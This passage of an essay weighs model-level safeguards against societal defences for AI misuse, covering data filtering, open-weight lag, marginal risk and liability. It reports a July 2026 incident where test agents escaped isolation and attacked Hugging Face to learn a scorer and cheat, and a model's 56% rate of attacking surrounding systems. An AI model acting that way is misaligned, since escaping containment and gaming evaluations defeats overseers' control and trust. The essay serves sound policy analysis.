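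O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with a public quiz on biology that is harmless but related to bioweapons. They first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original quiz. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format where they couldn't compare the options, and they showed no overall loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

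The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of updates, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, since the quiz and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

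The filtered models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, and they did well on the questions when shown a scientific abstract containing the answer. Another technique, circuit breaking, prevented this by training a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract. An attacker who already has the right document gains less from the model, since they can read it themselves.

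Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect was stronger in larger models, and filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones.

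*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses mislabelled data. It reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* directs dangerous material into a reserved part of the model during training and then deletes that part. When used to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge, but it slowed training by about 6%. Restoring the biology took seven times as much retraining as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from a trained model, although strict data filtering did equally well on that test.

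All three experiments used small models and stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge, so they don't show that filtering would stop a skilled team working with a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, because removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. Writing a convincing email is even less like a precise fact, and a model can learn it from almost any correspondence, so filtering would probably do nothing against phishing.

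### Harms with no human misuser

The examples so far involve someone who wants to do harm. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

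The society framing explains this kind of event least well, because there was no criminal to deter or customer to ban. Better security at Hugging Face might have helped, and so might a more carefully isolated test, but isolating the test was OpenAI's responsibility. Korzekwa had argued in 2023 that "public risk from AI begins during development, not at the time of deployment". If that is right, rules about who may use a finished model and most societal measures designed around users come too late for some harms.

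OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate route to severe harm, alongside misuse by people. It built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This suggests that training can change the behaviour, which no bank or website could have done. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to prepare Astra, so a perfect score on a similar test may be weak evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. Korzekwa's essay also warns that an AI's behaviour in tests is not a reliable guide to what it will do after release.

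One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". People can reasonably doubt this prediction, but the possibility is a strong reason to act on the model early, because the usual alternative is to wait for failures and learn from them.

### When the capability spreads anyway

A safeguard on one company's model does not protect against similar models from other developers. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. As more organisations do so, some will skip safeguards, and some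 countries will probably allow it.

The best models that anyone can download are now only months behind the best models overall. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. For hacking, Epoch AI (2026) put the gap at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Safeguards on closed models therefore give the public roughly three to seven months before a misuser can get comparable abilities with no provider watching.

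Supporters of acting on the model reply that this delay gives people time to adapt. How useful that time is depends on what they do with it. Six months may be enough to fix many software flaws, especially if defenders get a powerful model first. OpenAI was already reporting Astra's two zero-days to the software's maintainers when it announced the model's Critical rating. Laws usually take longer than that to pass and apply. Illinois approved its audit requirement in July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028. If the lag stays at three to seven months, today's frontier abilities will be available to download by the middle of 2027, well before those audits are due.

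Data filtering could in principle avoid the problem, since it protects a model even after release. But the developer of the open-weight model has to choose filtering or be required to use it, and neither California nor the EU can decide how a Chinese company trains a model in China. The EU can restrict sales of the finished model, but downloaded copies are hard to recall.

### Restrictions that block good uses

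The other main objection is that restricting dangerous uses also restricts good ones. Bernardi and colleagues call this the "Use-Misuse Tradeoff". A model without information about viruses can't help a terrorist make one, but it also can't help a medical student or a vaccine researcher. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems and long tasks unrelated to security.

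One answer is to give different people different levels of access. Anthropic's 2024 plans included vetting outside partners for trustworthiness and the value of their work before adjusting safeguards for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version for filtered models. These models can use information supplied to them, so a provider could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers, while the same model would lack the information to give them to an untrusted user.

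Vetting works less well for people with no institution to vouch for them, such as a student or an independent security researcher. It also suits specialised knowledge much better than everyday skills, because a provider can plausibly check the few thousand people who need detailed help with dangerous viruses, but not everyone who wants help writing an email.

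## The case for acting on society

In a 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model usually can't distinguish misuse from ordinary use, so most defences have to be placed outside the model. A provider can't, for example, vet everyone who wants help writing an email. Other writers want to act on society for different reasons, such as competitive pressure or the question of who gets to define safety.

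### The context argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has four steps:

1. Whether AI output does harm depends on what somebody does with it. The same email can be marketing or phishing, depending on where its link leads.
2. The model doesn't see what happens next. The user decides what to tell it, and a criminal can leave out anything suspicious.
3. The model must therefore treat both requests alike. If it agrees, it helps the criminal, and if it refuses, it turns away the marketer.
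4. Refusing everyone costs too much for most everyday tasks, so defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

The phishing campaign of April 2026 fits this argument closely. No model could have seen the sign-in code while writing the email, because the attackers' server created the code only after an employee clicked.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a propagandist adds misleading context to an accurate news summary. This may do more damage than inventing stories. They cite social media research that found true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

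They argue similarly that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to reliably avoid helping someone make a biological weapon, because most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. This example is less convincing than the one about emails, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments suggest that developers can sometimes separate dangerous knowledge from the rest.

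A model can follow its rules perfectly and still write a criminal's email, so better protection against jailbreaks wouldn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this concern while accepting that developers may be able to stop jailbreaks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* compares such a model to a bank teller who follows every procedure and still carries out one step of a larger fraud. Banks catch these frauds with transaction limits and alarms for unusual patterns, which don't depend on the teller noticing the fraud. The essay also warns that developers who see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code may skip their own security controls, but it gives no figures on how often this happens.

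Narayanan and Kapoor drew four recommendations from their argument. The main one is to defend "attack surfaces", the places where people misuse AI output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also work against phishing emails written by humans.

They also want people to judge a model by its **marginal risk**, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In 2024, they and a larger group of researchers found that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws but substantial risk by generating sexual images of real people without their consent. Such findings can become outdated quickly. Open models are now only months behind closed ones such as OpenAI's Astra, so the 2024 result for software flaws is weak evidence about today's open models.

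The other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to find out what new things a model lets attackers do, such as automating every step from scanning social media profiles to taking over accounts, and to warn the people who have to defend against them. They also want outsiders to lead this work, but warn that outsiders can be biased too. They point out that much of the early evidence on biological risks came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a movement that also funds a good deal of AI safety research.

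### The bottleneck argument

Even when a model helps with a request it has identified as criminal, its help may not cause much more harm. A **bottleneck** is the step towards a harm that limits how much of it occurs, and making another step easier may change little. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this idea to biological weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). An attacker with the right information still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and learn laboratory skills that people mostly acquire through practice. Governments can act on those steps now, for example by having sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders better. This also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

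Suppose an attack takes 200 days of work, including 20 days spent finding information. A chatbot that supplies all the information instantly saves the attacker at most 20 days, or 10% of the work. If a DNA seller refuses the attacker's order, the attack stops, however good the chatbot is.

The argument is weaker when the AI changes the chance of success rather than the time needed. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of finding correct instructions, then a 10% chance of getting the materials, then a 10% chance of making the weapon work. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%. An AI that guarantees correct instructions doubles that to 1%, even though the other two steps are still much harder. That increase matters for a weapon that might kill millions of people.

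AI may also make the bottleneck steps easier. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a general-purpose tool could be somewhat useful in the laboratory. In 2024 they criticised an OpenAI study of biological threats for testing only whether a model helps people find information, when the more important question was whether it helps them get a laboratory and supplies. The same criticism applies to anyone who assumes that AI doesn't help with those steps. The bottleneck argument needs evidence on each step, updated as models improve.

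### Resilience instead of restriction

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) places these arguments in a broader theory. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades, because organisations change their habits slowly. They expect benefits and risks to come mostly from how people use AI, so they want policy to focus on use. Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, as they acknowledge in their 2026 essay, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures.

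Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It involves preparing to limit the damage from harms without needing to predict exactly what they will be. Some of the proposed measures would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as encouraging open models, could backfire if AI became superintelligent, because open models can't be taken back once released. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these too, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

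"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts resilience with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. Examples include licences for developers, bans on open-weight models, and techniques that remove knowledge with both good and bad uses from a model. One objection is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If the restricted model leaks, or somebody finds a cheaper way to train one, people who relied on the restriction have no other protection. Another is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Google, for instance, added language models to its tools for testing open-source software for flaws. A model that refuses to look for flaws can't help with that work, and a determined attacker can still train one that will.

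Security specialists disagree about whether AI helps cyber defenders more than attackers. Rescorla (2026), a security engineer, judged in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models' hacking abilities, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it has been used to fix bugs in large numbers. There is less dispute about whether restriction can last. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people.

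In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal and favoured extraordinary government action against its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a 2026 essay that controls on AI would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the leading models. AI has no physical choke point like the enriched uranium that nuclear controls relied on. They accept that limiting access might help in the short run and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger, and they want governments to pay for better defences.

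Their tone on models has softened since 2024. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation, STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. A developer could accept this position and still spend heavily on getting models to refuse harmful requests.

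### Structures and power

Email filters and DNA screening protect a target from an attacker. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wanted policymakers to look at earlier causes of harm. They objected that people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to see only the last step before the harm, and so propose punishing the culprit or fixing the faulty system. They compared such harms to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

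Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better vision software would not have removed that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought legislatures, agencies and courts could remove it through regulation and liability that apply to every company.

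Some structural risks involve no misuse or accident. Suppose AI lets one country track another's nuclear submarines, which were previously safe from attack. In a crisis, the second country might feel it had to strike first, before it lost its weapons. Filters and takedown rules would not reduce this risk, and neither would one general's caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved better. If it would, the remedy has to change many people's incentives at once, which between countries usually means a treaty.

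The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson were more concerned with who sets the goals. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, they wrote that companies were investing in technical AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called for a **sociotechnical** approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Lazar has said this requires deep technical work combined with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

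Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report a mathematical argument for including more people in such decisions. The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a system that maximises some of the things a person cares about but can't measure the rest. Under certain assumptions, the system eventually takes so much from the unmeasured things that the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the person with many people who each care about something different. In that case, a recommendation system that ignores what one group wants leaves that group worse off than before, rather than just without the benefits. Some audience members doubted that the result applies to real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another.

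The sociotechnical view can also support changes to the model itself. At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on their rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias. The project was still a model-level measure, but it changed who decided the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's context argument gives no particular reason for such a project, because better rules don't give a model information about where an email's link leads.

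### Exceptions, and models that see more

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made exceptions for content that is harmful in itself and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and bias, and they excluded wrong medical or legal advice because testing the model makes sense in those cases. These limits make the essay's title too sweeping, as O'Keefe said in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, but the reasoning about phishing still holds.

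In 2025 they extended the claim to AI that acts against its developer's intentions. They again expected the main defences to be outside the model, in better cybersecurity and protected infrastructure, and called such a catastrophe speculative. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that position harder to defend, since OpenAI had to change how it trained and contained its agents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to this and similar incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they presented as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

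The argument's second step, that the model doesn't see what happens next, has also become less reliable. Chatbots in 2024 mostly answered one message at a time. An AI agent, as Rescorla describes it, can read email, edit files and run commands until it finishes a task. A criminal who asks one agent to study the employees, write to them and search their mailboxes reveals most of the crime to it. The model that estimated how much money EvilTokens' users could get from each victim had much stronger evidence of a crime than a model asked for a single invoice email.

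Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this in 2025. They pointed out that an attacker can divide the work so that each request looks innocent and only the attacker's code shows how the pieces fit together. They also opposed giving models more information about users to help the models judge intent. A chatbot that could read everyone's search history would be a tempting target for thieves, and it would violate *least privilege*, the security rule that a program should get only the access its task requires. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts least privilege first among its ten principles for managing agents.

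Least privilege is a good reason not to collect extra data, but it doesn't stop an agent from using data it has already accessed. An agent searching a stranger's mailbox for unpaid invoices can recognise suspicious activity without anyone's search history. Its user could still falsely claim to be an authorised security tester or switch to an open-weight model. The context argument now seems weakest for criminals who hand a whole job to one company's agent, and it remains strong for those who break the job into ordinary requests.

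Providers can also examine everything an account has done. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This is consistent with their argument that defences belong outside the model, since the AI company can still run those defences. People who cite the essay to show that society should be responsible for them instead are overstating its argument.

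Societal defences can fail too. Rescorla supports managing misuse at the point where it does harm, because skilled users can run open models without restrictions. Defenders have more context there, but they may not be able to use it. Rescorla adds that nobody can reliably detect much of the malicious content that AI generates, and that detection is imperfect even for sexual images of children.

### Who pays for adaptation

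Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists as one advantage of resilience that it "does not impose costs on AI companies", but the burden then falls on other people. A woman whose colleague posted a fake nude of her may spend weeks looking for copies, reporting them and explaining the picture to people at work. She may also take down her public photos, which leaves the person already harmed responsible for preventing another attack. A small hospital that needs better security because AI has made hacking easier has to fund it from its own budget. Neither of them built the AI or profited from it. This is unfair, and it also gives developers less reason to prevent harms, since others bear the consequences.

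Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection themselves in 2024. The best reply is that the people who act don't have to bear the expense. A hospital should install its own updates, but a government could fund them by taxing AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest such a tax to support journalism and the arts, and it could also pay for security or for lawyers who help victims. Restricting models also burdens bystanders, since students and security researchers lose useful help.

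Many defences would be worth having even without AI. The software updates that protected the financial company in NCSC's guide were worthwhile years before criminals had chatbots. This argument is much weaker for burdens that exist only because of AI, such as having to doubt every realistic video.

### Who has to act

Calls for society to adapt can also leave unclear who should act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires action from far more people than restricting a few companies does. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to pass warnings on to schools and small businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor blame slow progress on resilience in the United States on procedures that have accumulated over decades and the many ways one body can block another. A president can restrict a handful of companies without much help, which is one reason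 restrictions appeal even to people who doubt they will last.

The delay already has consequences. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in December that American operators of critical infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could safeguard against the risks. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay applying safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, quotes her remark that standards can take years to develop or change. Leveson wanted companies and government to divide responsibility, with government stepping in when companies fail, an arrangement that works only if each knows what it is responsible for.

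Defenders of the society framing can meet this objection by naming the person or organisation that has to act, who pays, and what happens if they don't. Two examples that meet this standard are "sellers of synthetic DNA must screen every order or lose their licence" and "platforms must remove a reported fake nude within two days or pay a fine". "The public must learn to question what it sees" doesn't meet it, because no one can tell whether anybody has failed to do so, and when people are fooled, the harm falls on whoever was in the picture.

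## The case for choosing harm by harm

Both framings generalise about AI harms, but a rule that suits one harm may fail on another. A third position is to examine each harm before choosing a remedy. People with opposite leanings accept versions of this. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model, but they also wrote in *AI Snake Oil* that people have to use evidence to compare open and closed models separately for each type of misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, defend restrictions on AI capabilities, but only when other measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to restrict the capability.

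The restriction can also apply to something other than AI, as in the bottleneck argument. Anderljung and Hazell's examples include export controls on the chemicals needed to make poisons, and ID checks or small fees that make it harder for propagandists to get social media accounts.

To choose between such options, a government needs to know how much AI adds to the harm and who could prevent it most cheaply. A framework for judging marginal risk helps estimate how much AI adds, and an old idea from accident law helps decide who should act.

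### Six steps for measuring what AI adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to know how much open-weight models add to a misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their 25 authors include Narayanan, as well as Lazar and Nelson, who favour the sociotechnical approach. The framework adapts a method that security specialists use to analyse threats, and it has six steps:

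1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts name the misuse, how somebody would carry it out and who that might be. A lone hacker and a government have very different resources.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** They ask how much of the harm occurs without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before they had chatbots, for instance.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
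4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little. It also adds little if existing filters catch phishing emails regardless of who or what wrote them.
5. **Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defences can improve in response, sometimes with help from the same AI.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One analyst may assume that models will soon be much cheaper to run, and another that criminals will be slow to adopt them.

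Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven published studies, each on a different misuse, and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of phishing, for example, didn't cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. An incomplete study can still be correct, but it can't show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

Distinguishing the threat from the existing risk also helps explain why experts disagree. One researcher may show that a model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, while another shows that the same information is already online. Both can be right, because the first is describing the threat and the second the existing risk.

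### Two verdicts from February 2024

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework themselves to two misuses, using AI to find software flaws automatically and creating digitally altered **non-consensual intimate imagery**, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

| | Finding software flaws | Making sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free | People used Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
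| Existing defences | Companies search for flaws with the same tools and pay outsiders who report them | Platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Users had adapted open models to depict particular people, and real victims had come forward |
| Ease of defence | AI helps defenders too, and they have better access to their own systems | Many of the models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible |
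| Verdict | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

A high marginal risk doesn't automatically favour changing the model. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models had made sexual deepfakes much worse, but they saw little hope of restricting models that people had already downloaded. They favoured cracking down on the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them. The capability framing therefore described fairly what had changed, but the more promising remedies targeted what people did with the models after release.

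These verdicts describe early 2024. The one on software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since then that the analysis needs redoing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that certain changes should trigger a new evaluation, because a comparison at release can't establish how much harm a model will do later. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical while it remained vulnerable to jailbreaks.

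The verdict on software flaws is also narrow. Kapoor and colleagues say writing malicious software needs its own analysis, and they criticise researchers who combine several threats under the heading of cybersecurity. They also acknowledge that the framework can't assess risks nobody has thought of, doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and won't get developers and platforms to cooperate.

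### The least-cost avoider

The idea from accident law concerns who should act. In *The costs of accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi defined the goal of accident law as reducing the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. The **least-cost avoider** is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Calabresi and Melamed explain that economic efficiency favours making this party bear the cost of the harm, which gives it a reason to act. They also count losses that are hard to price, such as the loss of a leg.

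When nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily get the right party to act. If it were unclear whether a developer or a platform could prevent fake nudes more cheaply, this would be a reason to put the cost first on the platform instead of the victim, since a large platform can bargain with a developer and a victim usually can't.

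Under the ordinary law of negligence, a court decides who is to blame by asking whether the defendant should have prevented the harm, for example by taking a precaution that cost less than the expected loss. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that a court applying Calabresi's test skips that question. It only has to decide who was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

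The two approaches can agree. In a 2003 case that Pardolesi and Tassone describe, a girl in Italy was badly hurt when she fell against the glass wall of her school gym. The Venice court found the public administration negligent, and added that it was efficient for the party best able to control the risk to bear the cost. The girl could have protected herself only by giving up the class.

In the phishing campaign, the two approaches give different answers. The attackers deserve the blame, but an employer that has done nothing wrong may be able to prevent the break-in by switching off device codes. A woman might avoid some deepfakes with little effort by taking down her public photos, but even if she were the least-cost avoider, it wouldn't follow that she ought to bear the burden. Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency as only one consideration, alongside the distribution of wealth and other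 reasons of justice.

Lawmakers don't always use this test. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law, passed that year, on discrimination cases where automated systems materially influenced important decisions. The law divides liability between the system's developer and the organisation that used it, according to how much each was at fault.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that found AI developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties that can prevent harm most cheaply. But a developer has few cheap options once criminals have downloaded its model. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same principle to whoever hosts a model, since hosts can monitor how people use it.

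Making the least-cost avoider liable can also fail when the parties don't know who it is. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) analyse accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If one party takes care, it bears the expense, but both become less likely to face a claim. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to the other, and together they take too little care. They show that fines can solve this, because a regulator can fine a party for breaking a safety rule even if no accident follows. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that this assumes an ideal regulator, free from industry influence.

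Their model covers cases where one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary, but AI harms often don't work that way. At the financial company in NCSC's guide, the filter, the staff and the updated devices each stopped attacks that had got past something else, so looking for a single least-cost avoider would have been a mistake.

### A simple model of a safeguard

A short formula shows why the same safeguard can do a lot against one harm and little against another. It is only an illustration, and all the figures that follow are invented. The fraction of a harm that a safeguard on AI models removes is

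*u* × *c* × *b* × (1 − *d*)

where

- *u* is the **uplift share**, the fraction of the harm that would not occur without the AI capability;
- *c* is the share of the misuse that passes through providers with the safeguard;
- *b* is the share of that misuse that the safeguard blocks;
- *d* is **displacement**, the share of blocked users who move to another tool and carry on.

In one hypothetical case, a type of fraud, half the incidents depend on AI (*u* = 0.5), half the misuse goes through guarded providers (*c* = 0.5), and 80% of blocked users go elsewhere (*d* = 0.8). In a second, nobody can commit the harm without AI (*u* = 1), most misusers rely on guarded providers (*c* = 0.8), and few have anywhere else to go (*d* = 0.1). The safeguard blocks 90% of the misuse it screens in both cases (*b* = 0.9).

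| Out of 1,000 cases a year | Fraud | Harm that always needs AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that depend on AI | 500 | 1,000 |
| Of these, cases that go through guarded providers | 250 | 800 |
| Of these, cases that the safeguard blocks | 225 | 720 |
| Blocked users who switch tools and carry on | 180 | 72 |
| **Cases prevented** | **45 (4.5%)** | **648 (64.8%)** |

Suppose banks introduce a payment check that works whether or not the criminal used AI, and it stops 30% of losses from the fraud. The safeguard would remove only 22.5% even if every fraudster it blocked gave up. For the harm that always needs AI, a similar measure that stopped 30% of cases would prevent less than half as much harm as the safeguard.

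Better blocking doesn't help much in the fraud case. Raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the harm removed from 3% to 4.5%. Also reducing displacement from 0.8 to 0.4 would triple that to 13.5%, but one developer can't do this alone, because displacement depends on what other tools are available. A company that reports only how often its model refuses is reporting on one of the four factors.

Restricting one model rarely pushes all of its misuse to other models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think switching between models is usually easy but not always. A criminal may not know which other model would help, and moving from a hosted chatbot to a model they have to run themselves can take real effort.

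The formula leaves out cost. Suppose the fraud costs victims $100 million a year, the payment check costs $20 million to run and the safeguard costs $1 million. The remaining losses plus the cost of prevention total $96.5 million with the safeguard alone, $90 million with the check alone and, if the two work independently, about $87.9 million with both. In this example, the safeguard is worth having even though it removes only 4.5% of the harm, because it is cheap.

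It also leaves out legitimate uses. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. If the fraud safeguard blocked $5 million worth of legitimate work, it would cost more than it saved.

The four factors may also depend on one another. Suppose half the fraudsters are unskilled and can't commit fraud without AI, while the other half don't need it. When the safeguard blocks them, 60% of the unskilled group and all of the skilled group switch tools. The averages are the same as before, with an uplift share of 0.5 and displacement of 0.8, but the safeguard now prevents 9% of the fraud instead of 4.5%, because everyone it stops needed the AI.

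The values also change over time. If good open-weight models became available for the harm that always needs AI, and displacement rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the safeguard would remove 14.4% of the harm instead of 64.8%. Criminals would probably learn to get around some payment checks too.

### Do small risks add up?

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes judging AI by its marginal risk because many small increases can add up to a large one. If ten companies each raise a risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though each company can call its own contribution small. The post compares this excuse to that of a laboratory that defends its poor security by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless.

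A commenter replied with an example in which three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The overall chance of disaster is about 89%, but removing one developer lowers it by less than three percentage points. The post's author had suggested that each developer's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total, and conceded that this was too simple. But the example strengthens the original worry, because all three developers could truthfully report a small marginal risk even though disaster is very likely.

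Williams and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks had indicated that they might consider risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable ones, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can assess each other's models and safeguards well enough to know whether such conditions are met. They also point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with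 the number of people using poorly protected models.

They nevertheless call marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline. One remedy is to track the total risk as well as each addition. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), developers should also express the addition in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For the same reason, a safeguard that removes 4.5% of a very large harm may do more good than one that removes 64.8% of a small one.

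### The moving baseline

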